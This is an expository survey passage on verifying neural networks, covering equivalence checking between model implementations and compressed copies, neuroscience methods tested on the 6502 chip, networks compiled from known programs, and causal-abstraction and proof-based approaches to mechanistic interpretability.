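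*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses rewrite rules instead of translating the whole problem into formulas for a solver. Each rule equates two small arrangements of operations that compute the same thing. The paper's tool, Scalify, applies the rules to both graphs until it has shown the outputs are equal or can go no further. Language models repeat nearly identical layers, so Scalify can reuse its work on one layer for the others. It verified a Llama model with 405 billion parameters within minutes, and found 17 of 19 known bugs and five new ones in Amazon's software. Zulkifli and colleagues say TrainVerify's approach can take days on very large models, though Lu and colleagues report no run longer than nine hours.

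One bug in Amazon's software rearranged an array incorrectly. Suppose an array has the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, and the next operation needs three rows of two. Reading the numbers in order gives 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6, while swapping rows and columns gives 1 4, 2 5 and 3 6. Both results have the right shape, so the software raises no error if it uses the wrong one.

### Emerge and SAT sweeping

Companies often serve a trained model to users with different software from the software used to train it. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library provides reference versions of many models, and vLLM provides faster ones. The two load the same weights but use different operations and store arrays in different layouts, with no record of which parts correspond.

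*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that finds the correspondence by running both programs. Its procedure closely resembles the SAT sweeping that equivalence checkers use on circuits.

| Step | SAT sweeping on circuits | Emerge on model software |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | Simulate both circuits and pair signals that have the same values | Run both programs and pair arrays that have nearly the same values |
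| Confirm a pair | Prove with a solver that the signals never differ | Apply a known rule, or propose a new one and prove or test it |
| Use the result | Merge the signals, which makes later proofs easier | Merge the operations, and any later ones that now match |
| Finish | Prove the outputs equal or find an input where they differ | Merge the outputs or report the earliest unexplained mismatch |

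In GPT-2, an early language model, both programs multiply an array by a matrix of weights and add constants, but one stores the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Emerge detects the swap by comparing the stored weights. It then finds that the two multiplications give the same values and proposes a general rule that the two operations are equal for any input, as long as one matrix is the swapped version of the other. If the rule passes its checks, Emerge can reuse it in every later layer.

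Emerge's main weakness is that it tests some of these rules without proving them. A solver can prove rules about rearranging arrays or simple arithmetic. But fast software often combines many steps into one kernel, a specialised GPU program whose internal steps Emerge cannot analyse. Emerge then tests the rule on random inputs of suitable shapes and accepts it if the results agree. Across five models, it used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. It proved 64 and only tested the other 22.

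The tested rules include those for attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different words. Every model in the experiment uses attention, so Emerge's equivalence results depend on tested rules and are not complete proofs. Random tests could miss a kernel that fails on a rare combination of inputs, just as they would have missed the Pentium 4's multiplication error. Zhan and colleagues saw no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong result.

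Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and identified the exact operation at fault in six of those. TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate values within set tolerances, detected seven and never identified the exact operation. Emerge also found eight previously unknown problems, which developers confirmed. In one, vLLM had left out an adjustment that an early Qwen model makes when it processes long texts, so short test inputs would never have revealed the problem.

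Emerge missed three bugs. Two were in branches of the code that its inputs did not reach, and the third was in weight loading, which it did not examine. Although the method includes proofs, its results still depend on test coverage. Comparing the two versions of a model took between 11 seconds and about six minutes, but the largest model had only 12 billion parameters.

### Comparing software by testing

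Many engineers still rely on tests alone. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a team that moved a DeepSeek model to different training software. The team matched the settings of each operation, then compared scores on three public benchmarks. The scores differed by less than one percentage point, which the team took as confirmation that the two versions worked the same way.

Similar test scores are weak evidence that two networks are equivalent. If two versions each answer 90% of the questions correctly, they could get entirely different questions wrong and so disagree on 20% of the test. Comparing their answers one by one would be more informative, and comparing their intermediate values would be better still.

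*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough system that Amazon uses. It checks each part of training against a reference that the software under test did not produce. One check runs a training step with the learning rate set to zero. The learning rate controls how far the weights move, so the weights should not change, and the exported model must match the original bit for bit.

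When a comparison has to allow for rounding, Plumbline measures how much the results vary between two identical runs and how much they change when the reference uses less precise numbers. It reports a fault if the difference from the reference is more than four times the larger measurement. For example, if the two measurements are 0.2% and 0.5%, a difference above 2% counts as a fault.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training systems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without an error message. However, Plumbline cannot find a bug in code that the training software shares with the reference. Similarly, Intel's proofs missed one Core i7 error because the specification contained it too.

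### Compressed copies of a network

Engineers compress a network to make it faster or to fit it on a small device. Pruning removes neurons or individual weights, often followed by a little more training to recover lost accuracy. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits. Both methods change the function slightly, so engineers have to decide what counts as equivalent. Two definitions are common, for networks f₁ and f₂ and a set X of inputs:

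- **ε-equivalence:** for every x in X, the outputs differ by less than a chosen amount ε, or ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every x in X, both networks give the highest score to the same answer.

Neither definition implies the other. If one network scores "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and the other reverses these scores, each score differs by only 0.02 but the answers are different. If the scores are 10 and 0 in one network and 5 and 0 in the other, the answers agree even though one score differs by 5.

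Teuber, Kern and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that checking top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. In the worst case, both checks are therefore as hard as proving a property of a single network.

A general verifier can handle the problem if engineers first join the two networks into one that takes a shared input and outputs the difference. This is the neural-network version of a miter, but it makes poor use of the similarity between the two. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the networks compute

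N₁ = ReLU(x)

N₂ = ReLU(0.99x)

If a tool bounds the networks separately, it finds that N₁ lies between 0 and 10 and N₂ between 0 and 9.9. These bounds allow a difference as large as 10, but that would require x to be 10 in N₁ and 0 in N₂. A tool that bounds the difference directly starts with x − 0.99x = 0.01x, which is at most 0.1. Applying a ReLU to both values never increases the difference between them, so N₁ and N₂ differ by at most 0.1.

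A good general verifier would also solve this example, because it tracks how each neuron depends on x. But it loses some of that information at every neuron that could be active or inactive. In deeper networks, these losses build up separately in each of the two networks being compared and do not cancel.

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, calculates a bound on the difference at every layer. If the next layer multiplies N₁ by w₁ and N₂ by w₂, the new difference is

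w₁N₁ − w₂N₂ = w₁ × (N₁ − N₂) + (w₁ − w₂) × N₂

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1.98, the new difference is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 9.9 = 0.398, which is exactly the difference at x = 10. If the weights are close, both terms stay small.

The advantage of joint bounds is clearest when the two networks are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two copies of one small network. Separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 1 in either direction, while joint bounds prove that the difference is always 0.

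### Why top-1 equivalence gains nothing

In Teuber and colleagues' experiments on top-1 equivalence, calculating tighter bounds on the difference only slowed the tool down. They had expected the bounds to help there too.

Suppose VeryDiff shows that compression changes the gap between the scores for "cat" and "dog" by at most 0.3. If the original network scores "cat" only 0.1 above "dog", the compressed network could score "dog" 0.2 above "cat". Top-1 equivalence covers inputs where the original network's lead is tiny, so even a very tight bound cannot rule out a change of answer.

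Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the same answer only where the original network is confident. Many classifiers convert their scores into confidences that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. If the confidence in one answer is at least δ, its score must lead every other by at least

ln(δ ÷ (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A change of 0.3 in the gap cannot reverse that lead, so the copy must give the same answer.

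The table compares VeryDiff with the general verifier α,β-CROWN on three groups of pruned networks. The last column counts only problems that both tools solved.

| Networks | Property | VeryDiff's proofs | α,β-CROWN's proofs | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.05 | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
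| Particle physics | Same answer where the original is confident | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

The speedups probably overstate VeryDiff's advantage. Both tools ran on a single thread of an ordinary processor, although α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics processor. Teuber and colleagues also warn that the speedup for handwritten digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend most of its time on one part of the calculation. The numbers of proofs are better evidence of VeryDiff's advantage, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit networks, 110 against VeryDiff's 62.

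Many of the pruned networks were not equivalent to their originals. Researchers had pruned 5 to 30% of the neurons from the ACAS Xu networks, and VeryDiff found counterexamples to 153 of the 306 claims of equivalence.

The particle-physics networks sort the sprays of particles produced by collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They must be small because the detector produces data so quickly. For three of them, both tools proved agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 99.99999%, which is a very limited guarantee. The property also relies on the original's confidence being meaningful, and it does not cover inputs on which the original is uncertain, where a copy is most likely to give a different answer.

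The largest networks in these experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about 2.9 million parameters. Teuber and colleagues excluded quantized networks because existing equivalence tools, including VeryDiff, don't fully account for rounding. Other researchers have built tools such as QEBVerif for quantized networks.

Some proofs about the original network can also be reused. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether combinations of active and inactive neurons that a verifier ruled out for the original can also be ruled out for the copy. This worked well for quantized networks, which suggests that rounding the weights leaves most neurons active on the same inputs. Pruning changed the activation patterns more and could make the search slower.

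### Networks trained separately

VeryDiff compares each neuron in one network with the neuron at the same position in the same layer of the other. This makes sense when one network is a compressed copy of the other, because each neuron in the copy started out as the neuron it is compared with. If the networks were trained separately, neurons at the same position have no particular relationship to each other.

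Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change the output, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so an ACAS Xu network with six such layers has roughly 10³⁸⁷ equivalent versions. Random starting weights determine which neuron ends up with which role.

Reordering neurons can be enough to make a layer-by-layer comparison fail. Suppose x again lies between 0 and 10, and two networks have the same two neurons in opposite orders.

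| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 5) | first − 2 × second |
| Network B | ReLU(x − 5) | ReLU(x) | second − 2 × first |

The two networks' outputs are always equal. But a tool that pairs their neurons by position finds that each pair differs by up to 5 and that the output weights differ by 3. If the tool tracks only ranges of values, the formula for the next layer gives a possible output difference of 30. Bounding the two networks separately gives 20, so the joint method is worse here. If the tool first puts the neurons in the same order, every difference is 0.

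Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in the scale of their ReLU neurons' weights. If an engineer doubles a ReLU neuron's bias and all of its incoming weights, and halves its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A tool that matches neurons by their weights would have to account for this rescaling.

A tool could undo both changes by running the two networks on the same inputs and pairing neurons whose outputs are proportional, much as Emerge pairs arrays. Separately trained networks are harder to compare because they may not contain the same neurons in any order. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained image networks with the same architecture from different starting weights and matched their neurons by how they responded to pictures. Some neurons had close counterparts in every network, but others had none. Some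 groups of neurons carried similar information to groups in another network, even though the individual neurons did not match.

*Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, gives more encouraging evidence. They reordered one network's neurons to match another's as closely as possible, then averaged the two networks' weights. For very wide image networks, the averaged network performed about as well as the originals, which would be unlikely if the neurons had little in common. The method worked less well on narrower networks.

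Such a partial match is not enough to prove equivalence. The average similarity between neurons is a poor guide to the largest difference on any single input, and each unmatched neuron adds to the bound. Teuber and colleagues expect VeryDiff's advantage to shrink as two networks' weights diverge, even when one network began as a copy of the other.

The networks are also unlikely to be equivalent. Two classifiers that are each 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of the test pictures. An equivalence checker can then do little more than find examples of disagreement, which are useful for testing but don't prove anything about other inputs.

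### What a copy inherits

Engineers may not need to repeat their proofs for a compressed copy of a verified network if the copy is equivalent to the original. Suppose they have proved that one of the original network's scores never exceeds 1.2, and that the copy's scores differ from the original's by less than 0.05. The copy's score then stays below 1.25, so it also meets a safety limit of 1.3.

The copy also has the original's faults. One of the ACAS Xu networks gave advice that broke a required property, and a copy that always gave the same advice would break it too. If a language model occasionally helps with a dangerous request, software that reproduces the model exactly will give the same help. Equivalence checking can show that compression or a change of software has not introduced a new problem, but engineers need a separate specification to find the problems that training left in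 the original weights.

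## Testing neuroscience methods on the 6502 microprocessor

Nobody recorded what the parts of a trained network are for, so researchers have to measure and alter the network to find out, much as neuroscientists do with brains. Such methods are hard to judge on a system that nobody understands, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an old processor with a completely known design. The methods revealed many patterns but did not come close to explaining how the chip works.

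### A chip treated as a brain

The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and Atari's game console used an almost identical version. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the chip's packaging in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the netlist from the pictures. The chip's 3,510 switching transistors are few enough to simulate individually. The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and let them alter any part.

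"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The study simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulator ran at only 1,000 clock cycles per second.

To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

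| Effect of forcing the transistor on | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

Neuroscientists also look for tuning, meaning that a neuron responds most strongly to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording compared the rate at which each transistor switched on to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's work and the screen change between stages of the game.

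They next looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent predicted the activity of the whole group very poorly. This can happen with as few as three signals. If a and b are random bits and c = a XOR b, no two of the signals are correlated, but any two determine the third.

Another method tests whether past activity in one region of the chip helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the instruction decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, influences the other registers.

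Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns that rise and fall over time. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but the researchers could name the patterns only because they already had a list of the chip's signals.

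### The Donkey Kong transistor

It would be wrong to conclude that the 186 transistors that mattered to only one game were built for that game. The 6502's designers finished it years before anyone wrote Donkey Kong, and they built general circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A neuroscientist might draw the same kind of conclusion about neurons after destroying a few and seeing an animal lose one behaviour but keep two others.

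A fault in an adder can easily make one game fail while the others still run. Suppose that forcing a transistor on makes the adder lose the carry from the lowest binary digit. The chip still calculates 2 + 4 = 6 correctly, because adding the lowest digits produces no carry, but it calculates 3 + 5 as 6 instead of 8. If Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers while it starts up and the other games do not, only Donkey Kong fails.

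Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its role is the operation it performs. They recommend proposing a role and working out what else should be true if the part has that role. If the transistor passes on the lowest carry, and no carry comes in from outside, forcing it on should cause errors only when both numbers are odd, and each wrong answer should be exactly 2 too low. An experimenter can check this with a few additions. The claim that the transistor is for Donkey Kong makes no prediction about additions, and testing a fourth game might well disprove it.

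### The engineer's explanation

An engineer would explain the 6502 as a repeating cycle. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and the decoder turns it into control signals. If the instruction is an addition, these signals send two numbers to the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The chip stores the result and fetches the next instruction.

The engineer could then explain each part in more detail. The arithmetic unit contains an 8-bit adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The explanation at each level is specific enough to check.

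| Level | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1 | Try all 4 input combinations |
| One-bit adder | It adds two bits and an incoming carry | Try all 8 combinations, using the known behaviour of the gates |
| 8-bit adder | It adds two 8-bit numbers and an incoming carry | Confirm that each one-bit adder passes its carry to the next |
| Instruction | The chip stores the correct sum | Compare the result with the instruction manual, relying on the adder |

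Each check relies on the level below, so the engineer never has to consider all the transistors at once.

Jonas and Kording's analyses did not specify what any part of the 6502 should output for a given input, even though engineers can write and verify such specifications at different levels of the chip. The analyses found patterns that follow the clock and transistors that Space Invaders needs, but these findings don't give engineers anything to prove. An analysis can therefore find structure in measurements without recovering the levels at which engineers can verify a system.

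A perfect simulation does not supply those levels either. The Visual6502 simulator already predicted the chip's behaviour without supplying them. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that reverse engineering should produce a short but faithful description of a system, which rules out storing a simulation.

### Objections and alternatives

Jonas and Kording blame the usual methods and think neuroscientists could understand the chip with better ones. If experimenters controlled the chip's code, they could run a program that only added, which would make the effects of damage much easier to interpret. A theory would help too, because someone who expects to find an adder can search for one.

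In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly counts as behaviour. They also doubt that a complete recording of a real game would help, because researchers would not know which of its countless patterns to study. An engineer copying the machine, they argue, would start with the game, including how objects move, how players score and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip makes this possible. This is good advice for finding out what a system has to do, but with a general-purpose processor, much of what makes the game possible is in the game's program rather than the chip.

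In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests working upwards from the smallest parts. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and observe its output, then do the same with small groups to identify the gates, then with larger circuits such as adders. This might well work on the 6502, but the experimenter has to know which transistors belong together. There are about 3 × 10⁵² ways to choose 20 transistors from the chip's 3,510, so finding the right groups would depend on clues from the wiring. Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy.

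A processor may also be a poor stand-in for a brain. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can sometimes take over the work of damaged neighbours. Jonas and Kording accept that their results may not carry over to brains, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and is completely open to experiment. A trained network is just as open to experiment, but nobody designed its internal levels of organization, as engineers did for the chip.

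In response to the challenge, *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* describes a circuit of fewer than 100 neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. The researcher worked out the circuit's effective layout and found connection strengths that would let it act as a ring attractor, in which a patch of activity moves around a ring as the fly turns. This supports the case for starting with a theory, since neuroscientists had proposed ring attractors before they mapped this circuit.

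### Damaging several parts at once

Removing parts one at a time can mislead researchers about which parts matter. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Cutting one neuron's inhibitory connection to itself did more damage than any other single change, but removing that neuron and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm.

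The neuron selects "no action". One of its inputs makes it more active, and the self-connection makes it less active. If researchers cut only the self-connection, the neuron becomes too active and the player freezes. If they also cut that input, the network plays normally again. Counting normal play as 1 and freezing as 0 gives a simplified version of the result.

| Self-connection | Input | Score |
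|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Cutting one connection at a time makes the input look irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead calculated each part's Shapley value, the average change in score from restoring that part, taken over every possible order of restoring the parts. Restoring the self-connection first changes nothing, but restoring it after the input raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is +½. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, but restoring it after the self-connection changes nothing, so its value is −½.

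In the real network, this method ranked the "no action" neuron as the most important, which removing neurons one at a time had failed to show. But Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They worked out the mechanism by examining the wiring and activity of the parts the method had picked out.

### More data from the 6502

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502 with far more data. They altered each transistor that behaved differently from the others and noted which other transistors changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, altering one transistor changed the other in only about 300 of 36,000 pairs. They trained a neural network on examples from one half of the chip, then tested whether it could find these causal links in the other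 half from recordings alone.

Each method's score was its average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every real link above every false one. Real links are so rare that a random ranking would score about 0.01. The trained network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, while none of the standard methods averaged more than 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games, which were not in its training data.

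This is a large improvement, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) now lists the 6502 among its datasets for testing such methods. But even a method with a perfect score would produce only a list of which transistors affect which others at a given moment. Someone would still have to group the transistors into gates, adders and registers.

### Networks with known programs inside

Researchers have also built neural networks with known internal programs, so they can test their methods on the kind of system they want to understand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights. One program calculates, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0,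 then uses attention to average the marks. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the network, so researchers know where to find it.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that packs the numbers passing between layers into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the originals was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The compressed network seemed to store each item's position as a single number, while the compiled network used a separate slot for each possible position. Although the training had penalised differences from the original layers, the compiler's record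 no longer described the network exactly.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter training method for keeping a network matched to its program. The method assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. Suppose a program calculates s = a + b and outputs 2s. For inputs 2 and 3, s is 5 and the output is 10. For 4 and 5, s is 9. If researchers replace the 5 in the first calculation with 9, the program outputs 18. The network must also output 18 when they copy the activations of the component assigned to s from the second run into the first. When they copy those of an unassigned component instead, the output must stay at 10, which prevents unassigned components from doing part of the calculation.

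Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 small transformers to compare five methods of finding the components that carry out a task. An automatic search called ACDC clearly beat a method that tests which whole components a network can do without. A fast approximation called edge attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version of it was a strong competitor to ACDC. These tests measure whether a method finds the right components, not whether it can describe what each one does, and each network performs only one task. Lindner and colleagues likewise regard success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

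*Pando* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained to make decisions by a known set of yes-or-no questions. An investigator sees the model's answers to some inputs and predicts its decisions on others. Tools that examine the model's internals did not improve on predictions from the answers alone, which is discouraging because the hidden rules were far simpler than anything in ordinary use. Results from such artificial models should also be interpreted cautiously, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how easy the models are to interpret.

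*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this investigation. Its method starts with weights that implement a known algorithm and restricts later training so that the network stays related to that algorithm. Chip companies similarly avoid optimisations they cannot easily check.

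## Finding verifiable parts inside trained networks

A trained network may contain parts with stable roles, as the 6502 contains gates, adders and registers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, and they look for these parts. Some also train networks so that the parts are easier to separate.

A proof can rely on a part of a system only if that part does its job for every input the rest of the system can send it, as Intel's execution cluster does. Most results about network internals are averages over sample inputs, which are weaker evidence.

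### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely reason, called superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Suppose two numbers pass from one layer to the next and have to represent three concepts: cat, car and cup. The network can give each concept its own pair of values, with the three pairs spaced evenly around a circle. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each number it receives by the matching value in that concept's pair and adds the results.

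| Present in the picture | Two numbers | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cup | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the layer recovers any single concept perfectly. If a cat and a car appear together, each of their readings is half as strong. If all three concepts appear, the readings cancel to 0.

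This arrangement works well when the concepts rarely occur together, and tests on ordinary pictures would show almost no errors, but a proof also has to cover the rare combinations. Chips also share wires between signals, but a control signal selects which signal uses the wire at any time, so the signals never mix.

### Matching a network to a program

A network may follow a simple program even if its concepts overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of when a simple description is faithful to a network. Roughly, a program describes a network if changing a part of the program has an effect that matches the effect of changing the corresponding part of the network.

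Suppose a network sees four shapes and has to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect, with both pairs matching or both differing. A simple program for this has two intermediate variables:

B₁ = (first shape = second shape)

B₂ = (third shape = fourth shape)

answer = (B₁ = B₂)

To test whether the network follows this program, researchers choose the activations they think carry B₁. They run the network on two inputs and copy those activations from the second run into the first.

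| Run | B₁ | B₂ | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, triangle; circle, square | True | False | No |
| Triangle, circle; square, square | False | True | No |
| First run with B₁ copied from the second | False | False | Yes |

The network passes if its answer also changes to yes. Researchers repeat the test on many input pairs and report how often the network gives the program's answer, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Gupta and colleagues used similar swaps to train networks that match known programs.

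The hard part is finding the activations that correspond to the program's variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that Geiger and others could not match the variables to separate groups of neurons in a small network trained on this task. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means replacing them with certain weighted sums. Suppose two neurons hold N₁ = B₁ + B₂ and N₂ = B₁ − B₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Neither neuron holds B₁, but (N₁ + N₂)/2 does. If both variables are 1, the neurons hold 2 and 0. To change only B₁ to 0, the experimenter has to set the neurons to 1 and −1.

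Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It leaves the network and the program fixed and trains only the mapping between them, so that swaps in the network have the effects the program predicts (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026).

Hardware engineers write a similar mapping between levels. Intel's team could take theirs from the design, read each value off its wires and prove that the levels matched for every input. An alignment search has to learn its mapping from examples, and researchers then check it on more examples.

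*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that a network and a program can agree exactly under corresponding changes without any indication of where in the network each program variable sits. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each program variable and one for whatever is left over. This is closer to what a proof by parts needs.

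### Mappings that do the program's work

A mapping of unlimited complexity can do the program's work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such mappings, any network that solves a task matches any program for that task, as long as the program's steps fit into the network's layers. The proof also assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible answer.

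Under these assumptions, a mapping can determine the input from the activations, compute what the program would have computed, and select new activations that produce the required answer. Similarly, an engineer could claim that some wires in a chip hold the product of two numbers even if the wires hold only the two numbers and the mapping multiplies them.

The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. On the shape-matching task, complicated mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random, untrained weights. The researchers then used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which, for instance, Ann and Bob meet, Bob gives a book to someone, and the model has to name Ann. The program they tested records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer.

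The most complicated mappings matched this program almost perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one of these mappings matched the program to it throughout training. Linear mappings, which include rotations, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

However, the learned mappings did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests they had partly memorised the names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether a mapping works on new inputs.

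*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a similar reply. It accepts the theorem and that such a network implements the program in a minimal sense. But it argues that a good explanation should predict what the network does in new situations, and that a mapping is unlikely to do this if it doesn't reflect how the network itself works. As evidence that simpler mappings help, it cites work in which variables found with linear mappings predicted how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

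Allowing only linear mappings removes the problem of trivial matches, but it could also hide real structure. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in ways that no linear mapping can read. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow, and recommend judging each case separately.

A prover has to analyze the mapping as well as the network, so a mapping as complicated as the network saves no work.

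### Proofs based on how a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check every one. On average, the models answered 99.92% of them correctly.

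Each model has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four numbers. By studying the model's parameters, Gross and colleagues found that the head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 11, 5, the head gives about 73% of the weight to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and almost none to 5, so 12 gets the highest score.

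They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each strategy uses a model's weights to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the model's true accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
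| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Also simplify a path that bypasses the attention head | 63.3% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Same, with a cruder limit on the error this causes | 0.0003% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

To cover the input 10, 12, 11, 5, the second strategy checks simpler inputs with the same largest and final numbers, such as 10, 12, 10, 5 and 11, 12, 11, 5. Because of a property of these transformers, a model that gets all of these simpler inputs right must also get the original right. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

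The third strategy relies on the head giving little weight to numbers far below the largest. It assumes that the most damaging of those numbers is present instead of checking each one. This weakens the guarantee because the assumed damage is often worse than any that can occur.

A proof can reduce this pessimism by keeping related quantities together. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a wrong one is f + g, where both parts depend on the same number y. When y is small, f is 0 and g is 10, and when y is large, the values swap. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average effect of y from g into f before taking the worst cases. Without this step, their guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

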